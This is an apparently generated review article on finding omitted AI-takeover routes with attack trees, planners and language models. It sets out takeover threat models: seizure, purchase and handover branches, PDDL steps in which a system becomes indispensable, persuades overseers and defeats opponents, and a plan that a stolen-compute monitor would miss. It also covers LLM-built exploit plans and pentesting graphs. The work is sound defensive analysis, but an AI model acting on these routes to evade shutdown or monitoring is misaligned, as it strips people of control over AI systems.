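# AI Red Teams and Automated Planners for Finding Omitted Routes to AI Takeover

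## Takeover trees and the routes analysts leave out

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world, and people can no longer switch them off or decide their own future. It has never happened, so analysts have no past cases to study. Instead, they list routes by which it could happen, so that developers and governments can build a safeguard against each one. The weakness of this method is that no one builds a safeguard against a route the analysts left out.

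Software can help look for routes the analysts missed. Automated planners are programs that search for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal, and they can check more combinations than a person would have the patience for. Language models can suggest steps. An AI red team, which is one or more AI systems told to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does, can try out attacks. Most of the experience with these tools comes from computer security, where attacks are common and a test can show whether one works. Nobody can run that kind of test on a route to AI takeover.

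### How an attack tree works

The diagram that such analysts draw also comes from computer security. Schneier (1999) explained it in *Attack Trees* using the example of a physical safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to eavesdrop on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers. The steps that the analyst does not break down further are the leaves.

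A route is a set of steps that together reach the root. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a thief wants somebody's PIN. The thief can steal the victim's notebook (n), or can intercept transactions (t) that rely on weak encryption (p). The tree is n ∨ (t ∧ p), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". It has two minimal routes, {n} and {t, p}, each of which fails if any step is removed. Doing all three also gets the thief the PIN, but that route isn't minimal because it includes unnecessary steps.

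A defender can defeat an AND node by blocking one step, but has to block every child of an OR node, because the attacker needs only one that works. In Schneier's example of a safe, he marks every route as impossible except cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, and either of those is enough. An AND node costs the attacker the sum of its children, while an OR node costs only as much as its cheapest child. Money spent on a better lock is therefore wasted if the owner takes bribes. Schneier saw the same mistake with PGP, an email encryption program. People argued about the length of the encryption key, even though recording what the user typed was far easier than breaking a key of any length.

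He draws a tree by listing the attacker's goals, thinking of every attack on each, and working downwards. He then gives the tree to someone else to add whatever occurs to them, and repeats the process, possibly for months. He warns that an attack may always have been forgotten, and he calls his own safe tree incomplete. The guidance has not improved much since. Oliveira and colleagues find that the notation gives its users almost no help in breaking down a goal or telling whether the result is correct. They also suspect, but did not test, that two people who separately drew a tree for the same situation would produce completely different ones.

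### A small takeover tree

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) supplies enough material to build a takeover tree. In Baum's account, AI systems take over by commandeering resources that people made or by creating new ones. People become unable to shut them down, and the systems thwart anyone who resists, including rival AI systems. Baum sorts the scenarios in earlier writing into two classes. In one, a single system quickly gains massive capabilities and seizes control by itself. In the other, people hand more and more of the economy to a network of useful AI systems, until the network can run without people and people can no longer fend for themselves.

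Baum also lists seven characteristics that a takeover may require, which he numbers C1 to C7. Six are abilities: increasing one's own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically productive work. C7 is having goals whose pursuit would end in a catastrophic takeover. His formula for the risk is

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

where P_T is the probability that the systems are able to take over and P_K the probability that catastrophe follows if they are. He does not work out the form of P_T, because the abilities feed into one another: manipulating people helps with hacking, and income can pay for nearly everything else. A list of abilities is also some way short of a list of routes. An analyst can learn from it what a system might need, and still have no idea what the system would do first. Baum's verdict in July 2024 was that language models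 fell well short, mainly because they were poor at planning. That verdict applies to the models of 2024, and the example below borrows only his account of what a takeover involves.

The root of the example is "AI systems control the world". It has three branches joined by OR, and each branch has three steps joined by AND.

| Branch | Gain resources | Avoid shutdown | Overcome opposition | Assumed probability |
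|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Takes computing power and infrastructure that nobody gave it | Moves faster than people can respond | Defeats opponents and rival systems outright | 2% |
| Purchase | Earns money and buys what it needs | Persuades the people in charge to leave it running | Outpaces opponents with new technology | 3% |
| Handover | Receives control of the economy from people, bit by bit | Becomes too costly to switch off | Faces opponents who have no independent means left | 5% |

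The seizure and handover routes follow Baum's two classes, and the purchase route combines abilities from his list. The percentages are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and have no value as forecasts.

### What one omitted route does to the total

Assume that the branches are independent, so that success or failure on one has no bearing on the others. Branch i succeeds with probability p_i and fails with probability 1 − p_i. The probability that every branch fails is the product of those failure probabilities, and the root gets what remains:

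P(root) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

For the three branches this gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 9.7%. If the analysts overlooked a fourth route whose probability is 20%, the true figure is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80), or 27.8%. Their estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly three, even though the probability they gave each branch was correct.

Omitting routes weakens the analysts' defence as well as their forecast. If they halve the probability of all three branches in their tree, the total risk falls only from 27.8% to 23.9%, because the omitted routes are as likely as before. Their own calculation falls from 9.7% to 4.9%, so they reasonably conclude that they have halved the risk.

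Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the next. Dependence has a limited effect on the OR at the root, though. Whatever the dependence between its branches, an OR is at least as probable as its most likely branch and at most as probable as the sum of its branches. The probability is therefore between 5% and 10% for the three-branch tree, and between 20% and 30% for the tree with the omitted route. These ranges don't overlap, so no correction for dependence could have made up for the missing branch.

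Many users of attack trees skip the formula and take the largest value under an OR. Oliveira and colleagues explain that they do this because an attacker with a choice will presumably pick the option with the best chance of success. Under that rule, the omitted route alone determines the result, which is 20% whatever the defenders do about seizure, purchase and handover.

Dependence between steps distorts the estimate much more at an AND node. Suppose the 5% for handover came from multiplying 50% for gaining resources, 40% for avoiding shutdown and 25% for overcoming opposition. If a single underlying ability determines success at all three steps, any system that manages the hardest one also manages the others, and the probability of handover is 25%.

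Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some scenarios. They think such estimates are still useful for identifying the dominant pathways and comparing countermeasures, but less useful for setting thresholds or giving assurance. The running example suggests that the estimates are unreliable even for the first two uses, since analysts with three branches would name handover as the dominant pathway when the route they missed is four times as probable.

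### How complete the published lists are

Nobody knows how much is missing from the real lists. Statisticians can estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next successful attack uses a route not yet seen, but they need a record of successful attacks, and none exists for AI takeover. The literature on takeover is, however, unusually candid about its own gaps.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, an engineer's diagram with the same AND and OR logic and an unwanted event at the root. Their catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. Lower down, catch-all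 boxes such as "other seed AI" and "other failure" cover whatever Barrett and Baum had not thought of. These boxes openly mark gaps in the tree, but a defender can do very little with them. Some gates are marked "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum could not tell whether one safety measure would be enough or all were necessary. They assigned no probabilities and said that their links to possible countermeasures were not comprehensive.

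Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, identified four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans and stressed that these can overlap. In a later book chapter, Sotala described the risks as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things going wrong could lead to disaster, which a takeover tree would represent as an OR node.

The broadest count comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They judged 12 of these to be concrete, meaning that the outcome was detailed enough for them to estimate its economic cost, so 12 is not a count of distinct routes. They grouped the scenarios by outcome (four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, and so on) because the mechanisms leading to those outcomes were mostly too intertwined to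 separate consistently. The literature therefore has no agreed or complete count of routes.

Some of the missing detail in published takeover trees is deliberate. Baum writes that no definitive list of the characteristics needed for takeover exists, and that anyone who could write one arguably should not publish it in much detail, since it might guide people who want to build dangerous systems. An outsider reading a published tree therefore cannot tell whether the author overlooked a missing route or withheld it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the field also has no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that loss of control is especially hard to map because there are no comparable historical cases.

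### Three kinds of omission

The simplest kind of omitted route combines steps that the tree already contains. The running example has three ways of gaining resources, three of avoiding shutdown and three of overcoming opposition. Picking one of each gives 27 combinations, but the tree includes only three. Some of the other 24 make little sense, but others seem natural. For example, a system buys its resources, avoids shutdown because people have come to depend on it, and then defeats its rivals outright. Sotala's overlapping scenarios are of this type. In one, an AI gains influence slowly and later finds a way to increase its power suddenly.

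An unlisted step is a different problem, because rearranging the table can't produce it. Baum allows for threats that "go beyond current human imagination". Broad leaves make these omissions hard to notice. "Avoid shutdown" covers every way of avoiding shutdown, including those nobody has thought of, so a tree with such broad leaves looks complete but gives a defender nothing specific to defend. Analysts can see the gap only when they try to split the leaf into narrower ones.

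Analysts can also overlook a kind of system or actor. Oliveira and colleagues observe that an analyst who draws a tree with a single root has to assume one attacker, or several who share a goal. Someone who imagines one ambitious machine will include the seizure branch but may miss handover, where a network of systems can end up in control without any of them seeking it. Barrett and Baum deliberately set such a limit by covering only AI that improves itself recursively.

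Some neglected scenarios do not end in takeover, the root of the tree. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers an AI that turns on its creators only to act more autonomously and to fend off takeover by stronger AIs. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough of an edge to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which is a lower bar than world domination. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a world where no single actor dominates, but disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms from AI make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe. He thinks that researchers have explored power-seeking AI relatively well and neglected the alternatives. A catastrophe without a takeover falls outside a takeover tree, which is a reason to ask whether the tree has the right root.

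### What each searcher takes in and gives out

A planner takes in a formal description: a starting state, a goal and an action library, which lists each step the planner may use, what it requires and what it changes. The planner returns sequences of steps that reach the goal, and related tools produce all such sequences as an attack graph. This suits the 24 unrecorded combinations very well, but it doesn't help with steps missing from the library. Somebody also has to write the library first. In computer security, an author can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

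A language model takes prose input, such as a description of the system and the goal, perhaps with an existing tree to extend. It suggests candidate steps and branches, and can introduce actors the analysts had not considered, so it can at least try to find all three kinds of omission. Generating a suggestion does not test whether the step would work.

A live agent is given an objective, some tools and access to a test environment, and it records what it did and whether it reached the objective. A success shows that the route works in that environment, even if it includes a step that no analyst had listed. But the agent can find only routes that the environment allows, and no test environment contains a world economy, its governments and rival AI systems.

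## Planners and model checkers that combine known steps

An analyst could go through the 24 combinations missing from the hand-drawn takeover tree in an afternoon, but nobody could do the same for a tree with fifty steps instead of nine and routes thirty steps long. Computer security researchers ran into this problem early, because attackers usually break into a network by chaining several weaknesses together. Sheyner and Wing (2004), in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, reproduce a graph of such chains that a red team at Sandia National Labs drew by hand, the sort that fills a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Model checkers and planners are two kinds of program that can do this work instead.

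### The formal attack graph

Sheyner and Wing start from a model M with a set of states S, an initial state s₀ and a transition relation τ, which lists the permitted moves from one state to the next. A state describes the attacker, the defender and the system at one moment. An execution is a sequence of states that begins at s₀ and makes only permitted moves, and L(M) is the set of all executions. A security property P is a set of acceptable executions, such as those in which the intruder never gains full control of the database machine. The attack graph is the set of executions that violate the property:

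attack graph = L(M) \ P

The attacker's moves come from an action library. An action can take the model from one state to another if its preconditions hold in the first state and its effects hold in the second.

A model checker is a program that takes a finite model and a property and searches for an execution that violates the property. An ordinary model checker reports a single violation, which the engineer fixes before running the program again. Sheyner (2004), in *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs*, argues that this works badly for network security, because administrators can't fix everything and need to see all the problems before choosing which to fix. His algorithms therefore return all the violations. For a property of the form "this bad thing never happens", the program starts at the initial state, s₀, and tries every available action from each state it reaches until no new states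 appear. It then discards everything that isn't on a path to a violation.

Sheyner and Wing guarantee that the resulting graph is sound, meaning that each route in it is a true attack, and exhaustive, meaning that it misses no attack. Both guarantees are relative to the model, which may not match the network.

Their example network has four machines, including the intruder's, and a library of five actions. The shortest route to control of the database machine uses four of them. An intrusion detection system raises an alarm on many of the routes, but the graph also includes routes that trigger no alarm, and these would be hard to find from a list of the five actions. In a larger version of the example, the graph has 362 states. Removing one action from the intruder's library cuts it to 213, and removing another cuts it to 66. The software also found a single action whose removal leaves no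 route. Identifying such a step would be very useful to an analyst of AI takeover, since blocking it would block every route in the model.

The definition can apply to systems other than computers. Sheyner and Wing say that the system under attack could be a city under siege or an electrical grid. The mathematics also allows for a model of AI takeover, so the difficulty lies in writing one.

### How a planner finds an attack

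A planner only determines whether there is at least one route to the goal. Its user usually writes the model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A state is a list of facts that are true. An action becomes available when its preconditions are on the list, and carrying it out adds some facts and deletes others. The planner puts actions in sequence until the list contains the goal.

*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-documented early attempt to use planning this way, an insider-threat system. The attacker is Bob, an office worker who wants to read a secret document. The model has 124 predicates, or kinds of fact, such as which room a person is in and what that person knows, and a typical problem states 200 to 300 facts. The 56 actions cover physical movement, computer use and dealings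 between colleagues, so a single plan can mix all three. The user writes Bob's goal in one line, `(knows bob secret_info)`, and can add a limit on the risk of detection Bob will accept.

Boddy and colleagues used an existing planner, Metric-FF, which estimates how far each state is from the goal and keeps moving to states that seem closer. This search is fast but can fail even when a plan exists. When it fails, Metric-FF switches to a slower search that always finds a plan if the model contains one.

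The first plan had 28 steps. Bob waited for the administrator to log in, captured the password and used it to give himself access. Boddy and colleagues changed the network settings in the model to block this and ran the planner again. It returned an 18-step plan in which Bob walked into a coworker's office and read the document off the screen. They removed Bob's access to the office, and in the third plan he attacked the coworker's computer. After they had blocked seven plans, the planner found no more. They then allowed the administrator to be malicious as well, and the planner found two more plans.

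These nine plans ranged from 18 to 44 steps. Six of them took less than a second to find and the slowest took 4.77 seconds, so an analyst could try a fix and see within seconds which attacks it failed to stop. The switch from an electronic attack to a physical one is also encouraging for finding omitted routes, because a specialist in network security might not have thought about who could walk into which office.

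Experts from the US intelligence community, who had helped to build the model, agreed that its level of detail was appropriate but thought the domain too small and the plans too short to count as a real-world problem. By informal estimates, a real-world problem would need a model about ten times as large and plans at least twice as long. Boddy and colleagues tested only one model, which they had adjusted extensively by hand, partly to help the planner run quickly.

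Size has since become less of an obstacle, at least for networks. *Using Planning for a Personalized Security Agent* (Roberts, Howe and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier work by Obes and colleagues with 1,800 actions, over thirty times as many as in Bob's office. The planner took 25 seconds to produce a plan involving 480 machines.

### The takeover example as a planning problem

A planner needs an analyst to supply the preconditions and effects of each step, as well as its name. The library below has four abstract steps from the running example, with preconditions and effects made up for illustration.

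| Step | Requires | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy resources | People trust the system | The system has resources |
| Seize resources | The system is running | The system has resources; people stop trusting it |
| Become indispensable | The system has resources; people trust it | People can't afford to switch it off |
| Defeat opponents | The system has resources; people can't afford to switch it off | Nobody can resist it; people stop trusting it |

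In PDDL, the third step would look roughly like this:

```
(:action become-indispensable
  :precondition (and (has-resources) (trusted))
  :effect (cannot-be-switched-off))
```

At the start, the system is running and people trust it. In the goal state, it has resources, people depend on it too much to switch it off, and nobody can resist it. Only two steps are available at first: seizing resources or buying them. If the system seizes them, it loses people's trust and can't become indispensable, so it never reaches the goal. If it buys them, it can become indispensable and then defeat its opponents.

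The successful plan takes its first step from the purchase branch of the hand-drawn tree, its second from handover and its third from seizure. This is one of the 24 combinations missing from the tree, and a safeguard designed for any one of the three original branches might not stop it. For example, a monitor that looks for stolen computing power would not detect this plan, because the plan buys its computing power.

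The planner also rejected one of the 24 combinations, in which the system seizes resources, becomes indispensable and defeats opponents. This combination fails because the first step rules out the second. The table of 27 combinations could not show this because it did not record what each step requires or destroys. The rejection depends on the assumption that the system loses people's trust by seizing resources. If nobody noticed the seizure, the route would be possible again.

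### A flaw that went unreported for 17 years

Experts can miss combinations even when there are very few pieces to combine. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) recounts how, in 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the principles of a family of protocols for secure communication. One of them lets two computers confirm each other's identity, and its core is only three messages long. Each computer sends the other a fresh random number, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it, and expects to get the number back. Burrows, Abadi and Needham later published a proof that this protocol was correct.

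In 1995, Gavin Lowe reported an attack on the protocol by an intruder who is also a legitimate user of the network. When computer A opens a session with the intruder, the intruder can relay messages between A and another computer, B, until B believes that A has contacted it. The intruder can do this without breaking any encryption. All the messages have the form that the protocol prescribes, and the flaw lies in how two ordinary sessions can overlap.

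*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) shows how a model checker called FDR finds the attack. Lowe modelled the two honest computers and the most general intruder he could define. The intruder could overhear or intercept messages, decrypt those meant for it, send new ones using numbers it had learned, and replay those it couldn't read. Lowe gave FDR these abilities without specifying how to combine them. FDR confirmed that the protocol correctly identifies B to A. It then returned a sequence of events in which B accepts a session with A that A never tried to start.

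FDR's role in the discovery is less clear than the story usually suggests. Lowe writes that he used FDR to discover the attack, and Meadows (1996) says the same in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*. But Lowe adds that he had already reported the attack in a letter to a journal, so he may have worked it out by hand first and then used FDR to reproduce it. Either way, FDR produced the attack from a general description of the intruder, and it could have done the same for someone who did not know the flaw existed.

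Lowe fixed the protocol by adding B's name to the second message. FDR found no attack on the corrected version, but it had checked only a small system in which each honest computer could run the protocol once. Larger systems might have allowed other attacks, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

Meadows explains why the original proof missed the flaw. Its logic assumed that participants do not divulge secrets, but the attack needs an intruder who will divulge them. Lowe dropped that assumption but made others, such as that a computer can always tell a name from a random number. Meadows dropped this one too and used a different tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer. She reproduced Lowe's attack and found new ones, including one in which a computer mistakes a random number for a name. She attributes the difference in results to the assumptions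 and to the fact that Lowe modelled only part of the protocol, and does not treat it as evidence of a weakness in FDR.

Researchers who check protocols this way generally assume that encryption is perfect, as Paulson explains, because they are looking for attacks that bypass it. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) objected that earlier proofs of Lowe's corrected protocol rested on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography", and they supplied a proof that covers realistic encryption. At each stage, researchers made progress by questioning an assumption, and more searching within the old model could not have replaced that step.

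### What exhaustiveness costs

Before a planner of this type can use a general step such as "relay a document", it has to create a concrete instance for each combination of document, person, machine and program that the step might involve. In Bob's office, this step has nine parameters. If each can take three values, the planner has to create 3⁹, or 19,683, instances of this one step.

Boddy and colleagues reduced the number of instances by splitting the action into a first half with five parameters and a second half with six. If each parameter has three possible values, the two halves have 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972 instances. They had to add an extra fact to ensure that both halves referred to the same relay, and they describe deciding where to split an action as more of an art than an algorithm.

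Splitting helps, but the planner still slows sharply as the number of objects grows. With 83 objects in the office, it generated 7,433 concrete actions and finished in 0.64 seconds. With 231 objects, it generated 199,932 and took 157 seconds, partly because the computer ran out of memory. Less than tripling the number of objects multiplied the number of actions by 27 and the running time by about 245.

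A full attack graph can be worse still, because the program must track states as well as actions. A model with n facts that can each be true or false has 2ⁿ possible states. In one test by Sheyner's group, a network of five machines with eight kinds of exploit needed 229 such facts. The model checker took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Sheyner later devised a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of states the attacker can reach, but that number can grow exponentially.

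Large graphs are also hard for people to interpret by inspection, according to Sheyner, who mentions graphs with over 300 nodes and 3,000 edges built from a library of only 30 actions. Asking a planner for one route at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the next plan is often the previous one with its steps reordered or a pointless step added. When Roberts and colleagues set two planners to look for different solutions to a set of security problems, only 42 of the first planner's 240 plans were really distinct, and 158 of the second planner's 244 plans were really distinct.

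### Attackers who never lose ground

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) avoids the exponential growth by assuming monotonicity, which means that no action an attacker takes interferes with any other action the attacker could take. Once a precondition is true, it stays true. Preconditions also can't require that something be false, such as "the alarm is not on".

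Under this assumption, the program no longer has to compare different orders of events. It keeps one list of what the attacker has achieved, starting with the facts that are true at the beginning. In each round it adds everything the attacker can achieve with one more action, and it stops when a round adds nothing. Each round before that must add at least one fact, so |A| facts require at most about |A| rounds. A round takes up to |A| × |E| operations, where |E| is the number of concrete actions, so the total is at most of the order of |A|² × |E|. The network with 229 facts needs at most 229 nodes instead of 5,948. Doubling the number of facts and actions makes the calculation up to eight times as long, whereas an exponential method could become too slow to use.

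The assumption excludes steps that use something up, access that a defender takes away, and the attacker getting caught. Ammann and colleagues say they do not model being caught. They argue that the other two exclusions matter little on computer networks, since a skilled attacker can usually restore whatever an exploit breaks. In more than a year of encoding exploits from courses for penetration testers (people organisations pay to attack their systems), their laboratory had not found one that made the assumption look unreasonable.

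This is fair evidence about computer exploits but weak evidence about people. In *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning*, a companion paper on Bob's office, Harp, Gohde and colleagues (2005) point out that monotonicity also rules out mutually exclusive ways of gaining the same access. Boddy and colleagues did not assume monotonicity, and doubted whether it was warranted in a model that includes social and physical steps.

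In the takeover example, if the model ignores the trust that the system loses by seizing resources, the program returns a second route that the full model had rejected: seize resources, become indispensable, defeat opponents. Ignoring losses can only make things easier for the attacker, so every route that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, provided the modeller deletes awkward preconditions but keeps the actions they belonged to. An analyst searching for omitted routes can therefore accept some false ones and weed them out later. The simplified model is poorly suited to judging how hard takeover would be, because a system that reveals its intentions too early may lose its access for good, and monotonicity removes this danger from the model.

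Other simplifications remove real routes. To keep their graphs smaller, Sheyner and Wing disable an action once the attacker has gained its main benefit another way. They admit this is "not strictly conservative", because an attacker might want the action for one of its side effects. Anyone who calls a search exhaustive should therefore say which simplifications it used and whether each could add false routes or remove real ones.

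### What a proof of "no plan" covers

Harp and colleagues say that if the planner finds no plan, there is provably no way to reach the goal in the model. This guarantee doesn't cover steps missing from the model. In the four-step takeover library, every route includes "become indispensable". If developers found a way to prevent that step, a planner would correctly prove that takeover was impossible in the model. But the hand-drawn tree also lists moving faster than people can respond and persuading the people in charge as ways of avoiding shutdown, and the library omits both. A reader can spot that gap much more easily in a list of four steps than in a list of 56.

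Sheyner likewise says his own graphs are only as good as their inputs. Attackers devise new actions all the time, and a model that omits one gives an incomplete picture. The list of starting facts can also be incomplete. Sheyner and Wing warn that a scanner that examines a network from outside usually discovers only part of the necessary information, so an administrator who relies on it alone can miss important routes.

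A library can also be incomplete because it omits an effect of a step it contains. Boddy and colleagues imagine adding an action by which an attacker recovers secrets from a computer's temporary disk storage. The modeller must then go back through all the existing actions and mark those that might leave a secret there, such as an email program that stores a password. If one of these effects is missing, the planner will overlook a real route even though the library contains every action on it. A takeover library would have the same problem with steps that change how much people trust or depend on a system, since nearly anything the system does could have that effect.

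Harp and colleagues still think planners have an advantage over attack trees that people draw from the top down. They argue that such trees closely follow the way the author thinks about attacks and inherit the author's blind spots, while a planner starts from an unordered set of actions, with no assumptions about what an attack looks like. This is a good argument about the order and combination of steps. But the library of actions also has an author, and the planner can't find routes that need an action the author left out.

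Even so, a planner makes analysts' work easier, because they have to think of every step and describe it correctly, rather than think of every route. There are far fewer steps than routes, and experts can check the steps one at a time, although for many takeover steps they can only judge whether the description is plausible.

### Persuasion, institutions and new technology

Persuasion is easy to include in a model but hard to represent well. In Bob's office, it is represented by facts such as `(trusts_instructions_by greg adam)`, which means that Greg will follow instructions from Adam. The planner can use these facts, and one of the nine plans involves forged instructions. But the modeller decides whom Greg trusts before the search begins, and the trust is all or nothing. Sheyner and Wing include an action that requires the attacker to entice someone into opening a web page, but they don't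 model the enticement.

In a model of a small office, it is reasonable to assume that an employee is gullible and see what plans follow. In a takeover model, a fact such as "the people in charge agree to leave the system running" would assume away the hardest part of the route. Boddy and colleagues also note that their plans don't account for likelihood. A plan that depends on fooling one careless colleague and one that depends on fooling an entire government would both count as possible.

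Institutions are easier to model where they follow formal rules. Rules about who may approve a purchase, how many signatures it needs and who holds the keys to a building translate naturally into preconditions, much like the document permissions in Bob's office. People's responses to an attack are much harder to model. Bob's first plan includes the administrator's login as a step because the planner can use an innocent person's routine behaviour whenever Bob needs it. Nobody in the model looks for Bob or changes the locks while he carries out the plan. The defender in Sheyner and Wing's network can raise an alarm but can't act on it.

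Sheyner sketches a remedy that treats attack and defence as a game in which each side responds to the other's moves. Someone would have to write moves for governments, companies and rival AI systems into a takeover model of this kind. Without those moves, the planner finds routes that work if nobody reacts, and some of them would fail as soon as anyone did. It may also miss routes that depend on a reaction, such as a government handing more of its defence to AI systems after an attack.

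Handover may have no attacker, but the formalism can still represent it. Sheyner points out that the actions in his models can be harmless events, such as the failure of a network link, as well as attacks. An analyst could therefore include steps such as "a company replaces its staff with AI systems" and search for sequences that end with people unable to take back control, without assuming that any system is trying to cause that outcome.

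Harp and colleagues suggest using a placeholder for technology that does not exist yet. An analyst can add an action that takes over a particular program, even though nobody knows of a weakness in it, and see what an attacker could then do. In a model of AI takeover, the added step might let AI systems maintain their own hardware without human labour. The planner would show which routes this step opens and which safeguards it makes useless, and the analyst could then judge how closely to watch for the technology. The planner could not determine whether the technology is possible or what it would take to develop.

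Placeholders also have to be fairly specific. When Boddy and colleagues made their model too abstract, they got two-step plans in which the attacker gains full control of the server and then reads the secret document. A takeover library that contained the step "invent a decisive technology" would produce a similar plan, in which the system invents the technology and then takes over. A defender couldn't tell from that plan where to put a safeguard.

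## Language models that write the steps and the trees

The planner that worked out Bob's attacks could use only the actions its modellers had written by hand. A language model might write these actions faster, and because its training data cover far more attacks than any one modeller knows about, it might include some that a modeller would miss. Some researchers use a language model to translate text into formal actions, then leave the search to a planner or a logic engine. Others ask a language model for the whole attack tree or graph, with the steps already in order. Both approaches have been tested mainly on websites and cars.

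### From a catalogue entry to a plan

*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) starts with entries from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws. An entry may be only a sentence or two long. The paper's example identifies a program and version that an attacker can disable by sending it poisoned data, but omits what the attacker must do first and what must be true of the target. The CVE2AP software prompts a language model to fill in these gaps and write the result in PDDL.

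The prompt describes the attacker, who has no inside knowledge of the system and can't break strong encryption. It outlines five stages: the target is exposed, the attacker prepares something malicious, the attacker delivers it, the target processes it and the flaw takes effect, and harm follows. It also requires, among other things, that each action be a single real-world step. The language model then writes all the actions, with their preconditions and effects.

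Next, CVE2AP adds a starting state and a goal and runs Metric-FF, the planner that Boddy and colleagues used for Bob's office. Each check takes milliseconds. If Metric-FF reports an error in the PDDL or finds no plan, CVE2AP passes the error message back to the language model, which gets up to three more attempts.

Cui and colleagues tested six language models on 21 CVEs that already had expert-written reference versions, using 12 variants of the method. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the six, 86.9% of the outputs were valid PDDL and 78.6% had a plan. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that they ran on their own server, 39.7% were valid and about a third had a plan. Returning the error messages to the model improved the results most reliably, raising the share of valid outputs by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a plan by up to 41.

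A plan can exist even if the actions describe the attack wrongly, so Cui and colleagues also tried to measure, in two ways, whether the outputs described the attack correctly. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, acted as an expert judge and accepted 93.1% of GPT-5.5's outputs. Only 53.8% passed a comparison of their text with the CVE entry and the expert's version. The judge's figure is doubtful because it is higher than the share of outputs that had a plan. If both percentages cover the same outputs, the judge accepted at least 14.5% of them even though no sequence of their actions reached the goal.

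CVE2AP doesn't correct the language model's errors of meaning because, Cui and colleagues explain, existing methods give a verdict or a score without identifying which part of the output is wrong. The model can therefore satisfy the planner by deleting a precondition that a real attacker would have to meet. The results don't establish how often this happens, because feedback improved the judge's verdicts by up to 12 points but slightly lowered the text-similarity scores.

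CVE2AP also handles only one flaw at a time, and Cui and colleagues leave chains of several flaws to future work. It can supply a planner with new steps, but nobody has yet shown that steps from different CVEs can be chained.

### When a new step doesn't connect

The four-step takeover library shows why the fit matters. The library has no step in which the system persuades the people in charge to leave it running, although the hand-drawn tree does. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to add one, and it writes this:

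```
(:action persuade-overseers
  :precondition (trusted)
  :effect (left-running))
```

The step looks reasonable, but adding it to the library produces no new route, because "Defeat opponents" requires the fact `cannot-be-switched-off` and a planner treats `left-running` as an unrelated fact. If the analyst changes the effect to `cannot-be-switched-off`, the planner finds a new route: buy resources, persuade the overseers, defeat opponents. The analyst has to judge whether that change is right, because people who have agreed to leave a system running can still change their minds, unless switching it off would do them too much harm.

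The language model could also invent a precondition, such as `has-human-allies`. No step in the library produces that fact, so the planner can never use the new step and misses every route through persuasion. If the model instead leaves out `trusted`, the planner finds a route in which the system seizes resources, loses everyone's trust and persuades the overseers anyway. Invented preconditions are the worse error in a search for omitted routes, because an analyst can read a doubtful route and reject it but won't see a route that the planner never found.

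CVE2AP's check would catch none of these mistakes. It tests whether the library has a plan, and the takeover library already had one before the analyst added the new step. To catch them, an analyst would have to ask the planner for a plan that includes the new step, or list every precondition that neither the starting state nor any action supplies.

### Machine-written rules and a logic engine

Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, address mismatched terms by setting a fixed vocabulary first. They use MulVAL, a logic engine that security researchers developed for attack graphs. Each MulVAL rule consists of a conclusion and the conditions it needs. The engine applies its rules to the known facts much as Ammann and colleagues' method does, and it also assumes that attackers never lose a capability they have gained.

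Stevanovic and Wachter drew up a list of permitted facts from MITRE ATT&CK and reviewed it by hand. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, then wrote a rule for each ATT&CK technique. The models could add a new term only where necessary. A second layer of rules connects these general techniques to things a security scanner can detect, such as a login form or an outdated program. When the software examines a website, three scanners supply the facts and MulVAL derives the attack paths without using a language model.

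The test used 54 web-security puzzles, each with at least one flaw that a solver has to exploit. People had labelled the flaws by reading the source code and the published solutions.

| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| MulVAL found a path to the goal | 54 of 54 |
| The paths included every kind of flaw in the solution | 28 |
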